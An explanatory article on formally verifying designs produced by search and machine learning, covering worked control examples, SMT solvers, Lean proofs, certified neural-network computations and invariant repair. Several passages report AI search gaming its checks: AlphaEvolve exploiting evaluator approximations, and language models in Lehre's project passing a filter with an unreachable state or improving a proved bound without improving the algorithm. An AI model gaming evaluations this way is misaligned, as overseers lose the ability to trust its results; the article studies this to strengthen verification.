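# Formal verification of designs found by machine learning or search

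## What does it mean to optimise a design, formalise it and check it?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system does what someone has specified. An engineer describes the system mathematically, states a requirement, and runs a program that decides whether the requirement follows from the description. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry note in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that chip designers routinely use such programs and that others widely use them to find software bugs and security vulnerabilities.

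In most of that work, a person had made the design and usually had some argument for why it should work. In optimisation, a program generates many versions of a design, scores each one, and keeps those that score best. The result may work very well, but the program gives no argument for why it works, so anyone who wants a proof has to find the argument afterwards.

### Designs that come from a search

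In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites, the Space Technology 5 mission, with an antenna on board that had been designed by an evolutionary algorithm. According to NASA's *Evolved Antenna*, the algorithm ran for days on a supercomputer and found a shape that most human antenna designers would never think of. The engineers specified what they wanted through fitness functions, which are formulas that score each antenna. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that when the mission requirements changed, with earlier versions already in flight-qualification tests, the engineers responded mostly by altering these functions and evolving new designs.

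An evolutionary search keeps a population of designs, makes altered copies of the better ones, scores the copies and repeats. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, the designs are computer programs, a language model writes the altered copies, and ordinary code called the evaluator runs each program and returns a numerical score. Evolutionary search has removed unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit, in a rewrite that Google DeepMind (2025) required to pass verification. It has also found fast cryptographic code in the CryptOpt project.

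Gradient descent suits designs that consist of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. It works out whether a small increase in each number would improve or worsen the score, shifts each number slightly in its better direction, and repeats. Tuning is the simplest method. The designer leaves one or two settings open and tries values until the score stops improving.

All these methods return a *candidate*, a design that nobody has yet proved to do anything. They try to raise or lower a score, the *objective*, which they can measure only on a finite set of cases. A good score does not explain why the design succeeds on those cases or show that it will succeed on others. Even within the set, the score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the optimiser picked the candidate for having that score.

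Searches have long found designs that score well without doing what was intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, observes that exploiting a loophole in the measure is often simpler for an evolutionary search than achieving the intended result. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, saw the same behaviour when they ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. When a problem required a property such as positivity over a continuous range, and the evaluator checked only a discrete approximation, the search could find candidates that exploited the approximation. Even a legitimate high score does not prove a general result. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) states that AlphaEvolve proves no theorems and that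 mathematicians must still turn a pattern on a finite test set into a general statement.

### What a checker needs to be told

That general statement is the *specification*, a precise account of what the candidate must do in every allowed case. It doesn't list the cases, and a candidate either meets it or doesn't. "An autonomous car keeps a minimum distance from every other object while it moves" is a specification once the distance has a value and the words have exact meanings. An objective would instead be a score, such as the average distance or the number of near misses over some number of recorded drives.

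Seshia and colleagues describe the usual verification procedure as taking three inputs: a mathematical description of the system, a mathematical description of its environment, and the property to verify. The output is yes or no, and a no typically comes with a *counterexample*, a concrete case in which all the assumptions hold but the property fails. Here, *model* means both descriptions together, because a proof applies only to the two combined.

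A proof depends heavily on how the environment is described. For a device driver, for example, the environment might be a model of the operating system, and *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that engineers write such a model to make their assumptions explicit. An *assumption* is any condition on the inputs, the environment or the arithmetic that the proof takes as given. Programmers call an assumption about the inputs a *precondition*. The allowed cases are exactly those that satisfy the assumptions, so each added assumption makes the claim easier to prove but limits where the proof is useful.

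### One motor, from tuning to repair

A simple motor controller illustrates all three stages. The motor has to move a part to a target position. The remaining error, x, is positive on one side of the target and negative on the other. At each step the controller measures x and commands a move of kx towards the target, where k is the gain, which the designer chooses. The motor moves the part by g times the commanded distance, where g is the strength of the actuator (the device that turns commands into motion, here the motor). The new error is x − kgx, or x(1 − kg).

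Suppose the designer tunes k on recordings from a single test-bench motor with g = 0.7, to minimise the average size of the error left after one step. On these data, only k = 10/7 reaches the best possible value, zero, because it makes the factor 1 − kg equal to 1 − 10/7 × 0.7 = 0.

Motors vary, though, and the designer wants the error to shrink for any strength from 0.5 to 1.5. In exact form:

for every x ≠ 0 and every g with 0.5 ≤ g ≤ 1.5, |x(1 − 10g/7)| < |x|.

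The condition x ≠ 0 is needed because an error of zero cannot shrink. Without it, a checker could return x = 0 as a counterexample, which would reveal a flaw in the stated property but give no evidence against the controller.

The claim is still false when worded correctly. At g = 1.5, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 15/7 = −8/7, so the motor overshoots the target and ends up further from it than it began. An initial error of 1 becomes −8/7 after one step, about 1.31 after two, and about 3.8 after ten.

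The counterexample gives only one bad strength. To find all of them, we can divide both sides of the inequality by |x|, which leaves |1 − 10g/7| < 1. This holds exactly when 10g/7 lies between 0 and 2, which means g lies between 0 and 1.4. The specification already has g at 0.5 or more, so only the upper limit is new. At g = 1.4 the factor 1 − 10g/7 is −1, so the error flips from side to side forever without shrinking, and above 1.4 it grows.

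So the tuned controller depends on g < 1.4. This is a *hidden assumption*, a condition that the candidate relies on but that appears in neither the specification nor the model. It is also *load-bearing*, because the claim is false without it. The bench data could not have revealed it, since they contained only the value 0.7.

One way to repair the design is to keep k = 10/7 and add g < 1.4 to the assumptions, which makes the claim true. Somebody then has to make sure the assumption holds, for instance by measuring every motor before fitting it and rejecting those that are too strong. A sensible limit would be some way below 1.4, because at g = 1.39 the error shrinks by only about 1.4 per cent a step.

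The other repair changes the gain. For the error to shrink at every strength up to 1.5, k must be positive and below 4/3, so the tuned value of 10/7 is slightly too large. With k = 1 the factor is 1 − g, which never exceeds 0.5 in size over the whole range, so each step at least halves the error. No other gain has a better worst case, because a smaller one leaves more than half the error at g = 0.5 and a larger one overshoots by more than half at g = 1.5. On the test bench, however, k = 1 leaves 30 per cent of the error after one step, while the tuned gain left none. The safe controller is therefore worse by the original objective, and an optimiser with only that objective would never return it. An optimiser that instead minimises the worst factor over the full range returns k = 1.

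### Three kinds of checker

In this example, a few lines of algebra were enough for the whole check. Larger designs need a program, called a *checker*, which can work in several ways.

The most direct method is exhaustive enumeration, which tries every allowed case. If the motor had only eleven possible strengths, from 0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, the program would compute eleven factors and find that 1.4 and 1.5 fail. This is a proof because it covers every case. Enumeration becomes slow when there are many cases, and impossible when there are infinitely many. Two 32-bit inputs alone allow about 18 billion billion combinations. Trying only some of the cases is testing, which can miss failures. Tests at strengths of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3, for example, would find nothing wrong with the tuned controller.

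An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) turns the question round. "Every case is good" means the same as "there is no bad case", so the engineer hands the solver the negation of the claim and asks for a solution. For the motor, the solver looks for numbers x and g such that

x ≠ 0, 0.5 ≤ g ≤ 1.5, and |x(1 − 10g/7)| ≥ |x|.

A solution, such as x = 1 and g = 1.5, is a counterexample to the original claim. If the engineer changes the upper limit to g < 1.4, the solver can show that no solution exists, which proves the repaired claim for all the infinitely many values. It does this by reasoning about the formulas rather than trying numbers one by one. The solver may also fail to decide and return "unknown".

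A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks an argument that a person or another program has found. For the repaired motor, the argument starts from 0.5 ≤ g < 1.4, which means that 10g/7 is at least 5/7 and less than 2. Hence 1 − 10g/7 is greater than −1 and at most 2/7, so its absolute value is below 1. Multiplying by the positive number |x| gives the claim. Lean accepts a proof only if every step is correct and explicit. In the workflow of *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026), a second program then re-examines the finished proof and confirms which statements it proves and which assumptions it uses. After that, people confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

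Proof assistants are useful when a claim covers infinitely many different objects. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a finite geometry built on arithmetic modulo a prime number. The evaluator could score a construction on many primes but not on all of them. For a three-dimensional construction, a reasoning system called Deep Think derived and proved a formula for the set's size, and another system, AlphaProof, turned that proof into one that Lean accepted. In four dimensions, the proof used elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

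A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim and *complete* if it accepts every true one. For example, with the gain k = 1, the claim that an error x between 0 and 1 turns into an error no larger than 1 in size is true by a wide margin. A crude checker might write the new error as x − gx and bound the two terms separately. Since x is between 0 and 1 and gx is between 0 and 1.5, it computes a range of −1.5 to 1 for the difference. This range is correct but too wide to confirm the claim, because the method ignores that both terms contain the same x. The checker is therefore sound but incomplete. Engineers tolerate incompleteness, even though it means rejecting some good designs. An unsound checker is far worse because its approval doesn't establish that a claim is true.

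### The loop on a spacecraft

Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, ran the loop on controllers for spacecraft docking. Each candidate is a set of numbers that specifies a thrust law and a *certificate*, an object that, once found, makes the claim easy to check. Here the certificate is a function, similar to an energy, whose value must fall by at least a fixed proportion at every step. A search proposes both, using a language model in some runs and classical methods in others. The checker uses exact fractions because rounding can make it accept a false claim. With ordinary rounded arithmetic, one docking time was computed as 10,000 steps when the true bound was 10,001.

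They also tested whether it matters when the check happens. Two searches used the same way of altering designs and the same simulated cost. One reserved half the places among the surviving designs for candidates that had passed the check, and 515 of its 10,120 new designs passed. The other kept designs on simulated cost alone, and none of its 10,120 new designs passed. Attempts to find new certificates for 9,399 of those controllers succeeded for two. On this problem, checking only at the end worked less well than checking during the search. *Learning to Formulate* (2026), which deals with the joint design of chips and their software, also runs the verifier during the search, so the verifier has to be fast enough to keep up.

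The docking problem has a limit similar to the motor's. The researchers tested 20 controllers that a text-only version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had helped to find for equal thrusters. When they halved the strength of one thruster, only 1 of the 20 still passed the check. Controllers from the classical searches passed in every run. When the researchers told Astra about the weaker thruster and let it search again, it recovered the original docking time of about 38 steps in all four runs that finished.

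### Four ways a check can end

A check may end in a proof, for example that the controller with k = 1 shrinks the error for every strength from 0.5 to 1.5. That statement then needs no further testing, but it is only about the model. The proof does not apply to a motor that responds with a delay, because such a motor does not follow the formula x(1 − kg).

A genuine counterexample from the checker refutes the claim, however well the controller performs elsewhere. For k = 10/7, the strength 1.5 is such a counterexample.

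The check often ends undecided because the solver returns "unknown", time runs out, or an incomplete checker can neither confirm the claim nor find a counterexample. Jain and colleagues tested a docking controller designed with a standard textbook method. It never broke a speed limit in simulation, yet their procedure found no certificate for it. They note that this does not make the controller unsafe, since other certificates might exist.

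Finally, a check can prove the wrong claim. Suppose the designer of the motor had written "for some g" where the specification needed "for every g". The tuned gain would pass, because the claim holds at g = 0.7. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) reports a real error of this kind. In that project, language models design search algorithms and prove in Lean how fast they run, and a series of formal conditions filters out useless designs early. One condition was meant to exclude algorithms that only guess at random. It required the algorithm to have some internal state in which its next guess is not uniformly random, but an early version did not require that the algorithm could ever reach that state. A model could therefore get a random-guessing algorithm to pass by adding a state that the algorithm never enters. The proof was valid, because the state did exist. Lehre changed the condition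 so that only reachable states count.

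## How is an optimised candidate turned into a formal claim?

An optimiser usually returns something that a checker cannot use directly. A trained neural network, for example, is a long list of rounded numbers plus the software that evaluates it, and its output can change slightly from one processor to another. Before proving anything about a candidate, an engineer has to define it exactly, say what its symbols mean and choose a statement to prove.

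### From a candidate to a statement

The engineer first freezes the candidate by writing it down as a finite object with exact numbers. A computer already stores a number such as 0.1 as a nearby fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so the engineer only has to declare that the stored fraction is the intended number. Any later training produces a different candidate, which needs its own proof.

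The frozen object also needs a mathematical meaning. Suppose a program averages two whole numbers, a and b with a ≤ b, by computing (a + b)/2 and rounding down. An optimiser rewrites this as a + (b − a)/2, rounding the second term down. The two always agree for ordinary whole numbers, but they can differ in 8-bit arithmetic, which holds only the numbers 0 to 255 and wraps around to 0 after 255. With a = 100 and b = 200, the sum 300 becomes 44, so the original returns 22 while the rewrite returns 150. A proof that the two agree under ordinary addition is correct, but it does not apply to the 8-bit programs.

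The claim in this example is equivalence, meaning that the new program returns the same output as the old one for every allowed input. This kind of claim suits a candidate that replaces a program people already trust. The old program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write another, but any mistakes in it carry over to the new program.

A claim about a controller that runs indefinitely must cover infinitely many steps, which can't be checked one by one. Engineers instead use an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For the motor with gain k = 1, one such property is |x| ≤ 1. Each step at least halves the error at every allowed strength, so an error of at most 1 stays at most 1. Checking this single step covers all later ones, even if the strength changes between steps.

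Other claims are quantitative. A numerical bound is a claim that a quantity, such as the error of an approximate solution, never exceeds a given value. A running-time guarantee is an upper limit on the number of steps an algorithm needs, as a function of the size of the problem.

Whatever its form, the claim has to state the range of each input and every assumption. The averaging programs need a ≤ b, because b − a would otherwise be negative, which unsigned 8-bit arithmetic can't represent. Also requiring a + b ≤ 255 makes the two programs equivalent. Someone then has to compare the claim with what people wanted to know, because a checker tests only the claim it is given.

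### A water wave from a neural network

*Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision* (Shavit, Wang and Buckmaster, 2026) goes through all these steps for a deep-water wave that travels at a constant speed without changing shape, under gravity and surface tension. The shape of such a wave satisfies Babenko's equation, which sets an expression in the wave's height equal to zero. For an approximate shape, the expression differs slightly from zero at each point, and its value is called the *residual*.

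The search used a physics-informed neural network (PINN) that takes a position along the wave and returns a height. Training adjusts the network's weights and the wave speed to reduce the residual at several hundred sample points, so it needs no measurements of real waves. The researchers first recovered three known families of steep waves. Starting from one of these, they then reached shapes that, to their knowledge, nobody had computed before.

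After the first round of training, the largest sampled residual was 1.52 × 10⁻⁷. Further small networks were then trained, each to cancel the error left by the previous ones. Together with a final conventional refinement, they reduced the largest sampled residual to 1.99 × 10⁻¹⁴, close to the limit of double-precision arithmetic. This objective is still measured at finitely many points, so it does not bound the residual between them.

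At this stage the researchers put the network aside. They replaced its output with a sum of cosines,

y(u) = a₀/2 + a₁ cos u + a₂ cos 2u + … + a₁₅₀ cos 150u,

where u runs along the wave and one period has length 2π. They read every stored coefficient as an exact fraction, and did the same with the physical constants. The surface-tension parameter, for instance, is 2233821443972785/2⁵³, or about 0.248. The network's weights and training history play no part in the proof that follows.

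To give this sum a meaning in Babenko's equation, one needs its slope y′ and its Hilbert transform, an operation that turns cos ku into sin ku and sin ku into −cos ku. Both are exact for a finite sum of cosines. The surface-tension terms are harder because they involve division by

D(u) = √(y′² + (1 + Hy′)²),

where H is the Hilbert transform. If D were zero anywhere, the residual would have no value there. The claim therefore has two parts, which the researchers proved for every real number u: D(u) is at least 0.3446588, and the residual is at most 1.78 × 10⁻¹³ in size.

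### Bounding the residual everywhere

The proof relies on interval arithmetic, in which a computer replaces each number by a range that certainly contains it. With three decimal places, for example:

1/3 lies in [0.333, 0.334]

3 × 1/3 lies in [0.999, 1.002]

The lower end always rounds down and the upper end always rounds up, so the range must contain the true answer, 1. Ordinary three-digit arithmetic would return 0.999 without showing how far off it was. But ranges tend to widen as a calculation goes on. The crude bound on x − gx for the motor was an interval calculation that had widened too far to be useful. Shavit and colleagues limited the widening by using 128-bit numbers in a library called Arb.

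Interval arithmetic on its own deals with rounding. The wave calculation has three more sources of error, and each needs a separate mathematical bound.

Truncation is needed because the surface-tension terms contain a square root and a division. Even when y is a sum of 151 terms, these operations generally produce a sum with infinitely many terms. A computer can keep only finitely many of them, so the proof has to bound the rest.

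Aliasing arises because the program computes some terms from their values at evenly spaced points, where a fast oscillation can have the same values as a slow one. For example, cos 9u equals cos u at eight evenly spaced points in a period. Working from those values alone, the program would count the fast oscillation as part of the slow component, and the Hilbert transform of the result would be wrong. Smoother functions contain less fast oscillation, so Shavit and colleagues bounded the function's higher derivatives and used those bounds to calculate the largest possible aliasing error.

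The function must also be bounded between grid points. If it is at most A at one point and its slope never exceeds C, then it is at most A + Ch at a distance h further on. The grid had two million points, so h was about 3 × 10⁻⁶. With a slope bound of 1, this argument would add 3 × 10⁻⁶ to the result, which is millions of times too much. The researchers instead used Taylor's theorem with the first six derivatives at every grid point and an overall bound on the seventh. The seventh derivative is multiplied by h⁷/7!, or about 6 × 10⁻⁴³, so even a very loose bound on it is enough.

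The program divides by D only after proving that D stays above zero over the whole period. The full run took a little under three hours on a university server. Its final interval had a midpoint of 1.99 × 10⁻¹⁴, about the same as the largest sampled residual, and a radius of 1.58 × 10⁻¹³. The certified bound is therefore about nine times the largest sampled residual, and most of it is an allowance for possible error.

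### What Lean checks in the wave proof

The Lean proof for the wave assumes two results from the interval program, the lower bound on D and the bound on the residual over one period, without repeating the calculation. Lean proves that the residual is periodic, so the bound holds for every u. It also confirms that the program's exact fractions agree with the rounded figures in the paper. The formal definition of the residual has the opposite sign to the paper's, and a further proof connects the two.

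A separate Lean library covers the general mathematics behind the calculation, including the Hilbert transform of a finite sum, the aliasing bound and the Taylor argument. Other researchers could use it for other waves. However, some of its theorems apply only if the program has computed correct ranges.

A mistake in the interval program could therefore make one of the two assumptions false, and Lean would still accept the deduction. This matters because a large language model helped substantially to write the program, and Shavit and colleagues consider the code too long and delicate for ordinary line-by-line review. They argue that the result doesn't depend on the language model's reliability, since interval arithmetic guarantees the numbers and Lean checks the reasoning. This is right for the part that Lean checks, but the numbers are guaranteed only if the program applies interval arithmetic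 correctly throughout, and readers have to rely on the published code and logs for that.

### Why a small residual is not yet a solution

The certified claim is that the frozen shape almost satisfies Babenko's equation. This does not imply that an exact wave exists nearby. For example, putting x = 0 in x² + 10⁻¹³ = 0 leaves a residual of 10⁻¹³, but the equation has no real solution. A solution can also exist but be far away. Putting x = 0 in 10⁻¹⁶(x − 1000) = 0 leaves a residual of the same size, but the solution is x = 1000.

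To rule out such cases, one has to know how strongly the residual responds when the guess changes. For an equation f(x) = 0 in one unknown, suppose that

- the residual at the guess is at most ε in size,
- the slope of f there is at least 1/K in size,
- the slope changes by at most M for each unit that x moves.

If 2K²Mε ≤ 1, an exact solution exists within a distance 2Kε of the guess. This is a simple case of the Newton–Kantorovich theorem. For x² − 2 = 0 and the guess 1.414, the residual has size ε = 0.000604. The slope is 2.828, so we can take K = 0.354, and M = 2. Then 2K²Mε is about 0.0003, so a solution lies within 0.00043 of the guess. The true distance to √2 is about 0.00021. The theorem does not apply to x² + 10⁻¹³ = 0 with the guess x = 0, because the slope there is zero and no K exists.

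The same reasoning works when the unknown is a whole wave, but the slope then becomes an operator on functions, and bounding its inverse takes considerable work. Shavit and colleagues did not attempt that bound, and they state that their theorem proves neither existence nor uniqueness. Their own bound supplies ε, one of the inputs such a proof would need. *A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method* (2026) provides Lean tools for one established way of completing the argument.

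### The unfinished Euler proof

The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3* (Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar, September 2026) reports a candidate in unbounded space, also found with a PINN. The researchers assumed that the flow keeps its shape while it shrinks and drifts along an axis, so the search only has to find that shape, called the profile. Earlier PINNs had tended to settle on trivial solutions, which the researchers avoided by adding constraints and leaving the drift speed free.

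The Euler profile is also certified, to the extent that its residual has a rigorous bound. The profile was represented as a fixed spline, a set of polynomial pieces joined together, and its residual was bounded with Arb. The bound is of order 10⁻³ at the worst point and 10⁻⁵ in root mean square, which is far looser than the water-wave bound, although the two equations have different scales.

To obtain an exact flow that becomes singular, the researchers have to show that the profile is stable, meaning that small disturbances stay under control as the flow shrinks. *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3* (Duruisseaux, Ganeshram and colleagues, 2026) reduced this question to a large but finite list of explicit inequalities, with constants that interval arithmetic could bound. The proof succeeds if the damping, which shrinks disturbances, outweighs everything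 that makes them grow. In the numerical results, damping is present over most of the region. The difficult areas surround two points where the flow carries disturbances away only slowly, and each needs separate treatment.

At the time, the theorem guaranteed the singularity only if all the inequalities held with some margin. Tao (2026), a mathematician who works on these equations, called the profile promising but wrote that its stability had not been rigorously proved and that a proof might take enormous effort. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that mathematicians believed the Euler equations have no stable singularities in space without boundaries. If that is true even for flows with the symmetry assumed here, at least one of the inequalities must fail.

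As of early December 2026, no published paper appears to complete the certification. In November, *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026) constructed a singularity by a different method, for a fluid in a periodic box. It builds a sequence of approximate flows whose residuals tend to zero and proves that the sequence converges to an exact flow. The result doesn't settle whether the neural network's profile is stable.

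### AutoOPT: from a table to a theorem

The wave and the Euler profile are single objects, but an algorithm designer usually wants a claim that covers infinitely many cases, which a fixed table of numbers can't provide. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* describes AutoOPT, a system that addresses this problem for gradient methods, which look for the minimum of a function by moving downhill in steps.

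The user chooses a class of functions, a number of steps N and a measure of success. The class contains infinitely many functions, but a method with N steps uses information about a function only at the points it visits. A known technique can therefore turn the worst case over the whole class into a finite problem about the values and slopes at those points. AutoOPT then searches jointly for the step sizes and a certificate of their worst-case performance.

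In one case study this produced a table of step sizes for every N from 1 to 25. A language model examined the table and proposed a formula for all N, based on numbers ρ₀, ρ₁, … that fall from 1 to 0 and satisfy

Ω(ρₖ − ρₖ₊₁)² = ρₖ(1 − ρₖ₊₁²) for k = 0, 1, …, N.

For N = 1, we have ρ₀ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0, so the two equations reduce to Ω = (1 + ρ₁)/(1 − ρ₁) and Ω = 1/ρ₁. Their solution is ρ₁ = √2 − 1 and Ω = √2 + 1. These values determine the step sizes, and Ω also determines the guarantee.

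The theorem assumes that the function is convex (bowl-shaped), that it has a minimum, and that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. If the starting point is a distance R from the minimum, the squared size of the gradient after N steps is at most L²R²/Ω², which is less than 47.3 L²R²/(N + 1)⁴. The best earlier guarantee had a constant of 64 instead of 47.3, so for large N the new bound is smaller by a factor of about 1.35.

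The other case study was of a method that earlier researchers had known only as numerical step sizes for N from 1 to 5. AutoOPT found a formula for every N. The method applies to functions whose curvature is at least some μ > 0, and each step multiplies the guaranteed upper bound on the gap between the function's value and its minimum by (1 − √(μ/L))².

Lean accepted the proofs for both methods, which are 7,384 and 7,985 lines of code long. Unlike the water-wave proof, neither proof uses any output of the numerical search as an assumption, so an error in the search could not make the theorems false. People then confirmed that the formal statements matched those in the paper. For the method with known curvature, the team kept the statements in files without proofs, which made it clearer what the second checking program was comparing.

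The formal claim is narrower than the paper's description of the method. The paper presents the first method as the best possible among those with fixed step sizes. The ten theorems that Lean checked for it establish its formula and guarantees, but not that it is the best. The evidence for that is numerical. AutoOPT searched for a global optimum, up to small tolerances, only for N from 1 to 5, and found local optima for larger N.

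### Running-time bounds without test runs

In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre dropped empirical scoring of algorithms. Each algorithm searches for a best string of n bits and can learn about a string only by querying its score. The running time is the number of queries before the algorithm first tries a best string. The claim to prove is that the expected running time stays below some formula in n, for every n ≥ 3 and every instance of the problem.

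Asking for such a proof in one go seldom works, so Lehre split it into stages. The language model has to define a *potential*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the algorithm is from success and is 0 only when it has succeeded. It then proves three facts about each query made before success:

- with probability at least p, the potential falls by at least ε;
- with probability at most p/2, it rises at all;
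- with probability at most εp/4, it rises by more than ε.

On average, the falls lower the potential by at least εp per query. Small rises raise it by at most εp/2, and large ones by at most εp/4, since no rise can exceed 1. The potential therefore falls by at least εp/4 per query on average. It starts no higher than 1, so the expected number of queries is at most 4/(εp).

Of 15 runs with leading models, 12 produced a complete, machine-checked bound. The best result was for CycleUncover, a puzzle that Lehre invented so that the models could not have seen a solution. Its bits stand for points on a hidden ring, and the task is to select as many points as possible without selecting two neighbours. A standard evolutionary algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with n, whereas the proved bound for the model's algorithm grows only as n². The model's algorithm tests pairs of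 points to find which are neighbours, colours the points alternately around the ring, and then selects one colour.

Other bounds are true but loose. On a simple problem called OneMax, the model proved a bound of order n³ for an algorithm whose real running time is of order n log n. On another, LeadingOnes, it again proved a bound of order n³, though the real running time is of order n². Lehre traced the extra factor to a weak inequality in the proof and added a stronger one to the problem description. In a new run, the model designed the same kind of algorithm and proved a bound of order n². A poor bound may therefore come from a poor proof, so a search that ranked designs by their proved bounds could reject good ones.

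The staging also affects what the model designs. When Lehre simply asked for an algorithm with a better bound than random search on CycleUncover, the model returned random search. It had found that the puzzle has two best strings, which halves the expected number of queries, so it could prove a better bound without changing the algorithm.

For two of the completed runs, the bound omits most of the computation. The task was to find the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link, a problem with no known fast general method. In one run, the model's algorithm used queries to discover all the links, computed the answer without further queries, and then submitted it. Lean accepted a bound of order n³, which is correct as a count of queries. However, the specification did not limit the computation between queries, which may take exponentially long for this problem.

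## What can a failed proof mean?

Many proof attempts fail, and the checker's message often gives little indication of why. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (Huang, Meyer and Oriol, 2026) shows a typical message from a prover for the programming language Eiffel. The message, that a requirement "may be violated", means only that the prover could not prove the requirement. The program may contain a bug, but the requirement could also be wrong, the proof could lack an intermediate step, or the problem could be too hard for the prover.

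It helps to separate six causes, because each calls for a different repair.

| Cause | Test that identifies it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate is wrong | It breaks the requirement when run on the counterexample, and it has to handle that case | The candidate |
| An assumption is missing | It breaks the requirement when run, but only in cases nobody needs it to handle | The assumptions |
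| The invariant is too weak | The counterexample begins in a state that the system never reaches | The invariant |
| The model is too coarse | The model can follow the counterexample, but the real system cannot | The model |
| The checker ran out of time or power | There is no counterexample, and more time, another checker or an extra lemma proves the same claim | The proof or the checker |
| The claim is misstated | The formal claim fails in a case where the intended one holds | The specification |

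### Replaying the counterexample

When the checker returns a counterexample, the engineer can run the real candidate on it. Huang and colleagues' tool, Proof2Test, automates this. One of their programs should return the largest number in a list, but the prover could not show that it does. The solver's first counterexample was a list of 11,800 numbers. Proof2Test had the solver search for smaller ones until it found the list 0, 1, and then wrote a test that runs the program on it. The program returned 0 because its loop stopped one entry too early. The candidate was wrong, and changing ≥ to > in the loop's exit condition fixed it.

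The generated test passes in a small proportion of cases. According to Huang and colleagues, the program then usually does what the programmer intended, and the specification is incomplete. In Eiffel the specification includes the loop invariants, so the proof may have failed because of a misstated claim or a weak invariant.

If the real candidate fails, someone still has to decide whether the case matters. The tuned motor controller, for example, fails at a motor strength of 1.5. If the factory might install such a motor, the controller is wrong. If it only installs motors with strengths below 1.4, the controller is fine and the specification lacks an assumption. The replay is the same in both cases, so the engineer has to find out which motors the factory uses.

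### A true claim that induction cannot prove

Suppose a counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at every step. The claim is that it never equals 7. This is true, since the counter only visits 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. To prove it by induction, a checker needs two facts:

- the claim holds at the start, so 0 ≠ 7;
- every step preserves it, so if n ≠ 7 then n + 2 ≠ 7.

The second is false for n = 5, because 5 ≠ 7 but 5 + 2 = 7. The checker therefore returns 5 as a counterexample, even though the counter never reaches 5. The check must include 5 because the only condition on the current value is n ≠ 7.

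Adding "n is even" to the invariant completes the proof without changing the counter or the claim about it. Zero is even, and if n is even then n + 2 is also even, so it cannot be 7.

*CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) calls a state like 5 a counterexample to induction. If the claim is true, such a state must be unreachable, because otherwise the system could reach it and then take the bad step. But a false claim fails in the same way. For "the counter never equals 8", the checker returns 6, and the counter reaches 6 after three steps and 8 after four.

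Searching forward from the start can tell the two apart. Su and colleagues use bounded model checking, which looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps. It finds a violation at step four for 8 and none for 7. But a search of a thousand steps can't rule out a violation at step 1,001, so the proof for 7 still needs the invariant.

Excluding counterexamples one at a time is a slow way to strengthen an invariant. If we add n ≠ 5, the checker returns 3, then 1. Once we exclude 1 as well, the proof succeeds, provided the counter holds no negative numbers. Proving this way that the counter never equals 1,000,001 would take half a million exclusions, whereas adding the single condition that n is even is enough to prove it.

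Su and colleagues describe a circuit with the same difficulty. Over two clock cycles, one half computes (a + b) + c and the other computes (a + c) + b, and the checker must prove that the results always agree. Induction fails because the checker may start from stored intermediate values that no single set of inputs could have produced. The missing invariant is that the intermediate values in one half have the same sum as those in the other. A standard algorithm that builds invariants from individual bits needs a number of conditions that grows exponentially with the width of the numbers. CIll instead gives the failing state to a language model, which proposes an invariant that CIll then checks. The researchers used this method to verify two processor cores against the rules of the RISC-V instruction set, with simplified stand-ins for multiplication and division.

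Finding the invariant seems to be a major obstacle for current AI systems. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on proofs about real-world systems described in the specification language TLA+. Only 21 of the 2,068 failed attempts it analyzes were timeouts. In 1,455, the agent either failed to find a strong enough invariant or proved some helper lemmas without connecting them to the target. In another 537, it handed the whole proof to automatic tools without breaking it into steps.

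A readable counterexample makes the repair easier. *ExVerus* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) works with Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. For a program that finds the largest entry in a list, Verus produced a solver query of 7,083 lines. The solver returned "unknown", and its log included a list of 1,681 entries, most of them unspecified. ExVerus then had a language model write a much smaller query about lists with two entries, and the solver returned a readable case in which both entries are −1 and the program has recorded 0 as the largest so far.

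ExVerus then inserts these values into a copy of the loop and uses Verus to confirm that the invariant holds before one pass and fails after it. This check doesn't show whether the program can ever reach a state with these values, so a language model judges that separately. If the program can reach the state, the invariant is false and needs replacing; otherwise, it needs strengthening.

### A model that leaves too much out

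Engineers often simplify a model so that a checker can handle it. The simplified model can usually do everything the real system can, and more. A proof about such a model then also holds for the real system. A counterexample, however, may use behaviour that the real system lacks, in which case it is called a *spurious counterexample*.

Suppose a model of the counter records only whether the value is below 7, equal to 7 or above 7. The model doesn't distinguish between 4, 5 and 6, so a step from "below 7" can lead to any of the three categories. It therefore allows the path "below 7, then equal to 7", which violates the claim. The exact counter can't follow this path because its first step goes from 0 to 2.

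We can fix this by adding back a detail that rules out the path. If the model also records whether the value is odd or even, the counter starts at "below 7 and even" and can only move to other even values. The path to 7 disappears and the check succeeds. *IC3 Modulo Theories via Implicit Predicate Abstraction* (2013) describes an algorithm that automates this refinement. Its model keeps only the answers to certain yes-or-no questions about the state. The algorithm reports a violation only if it can reproduce the path in the full system. Otherwise, it adds questions and tries again.

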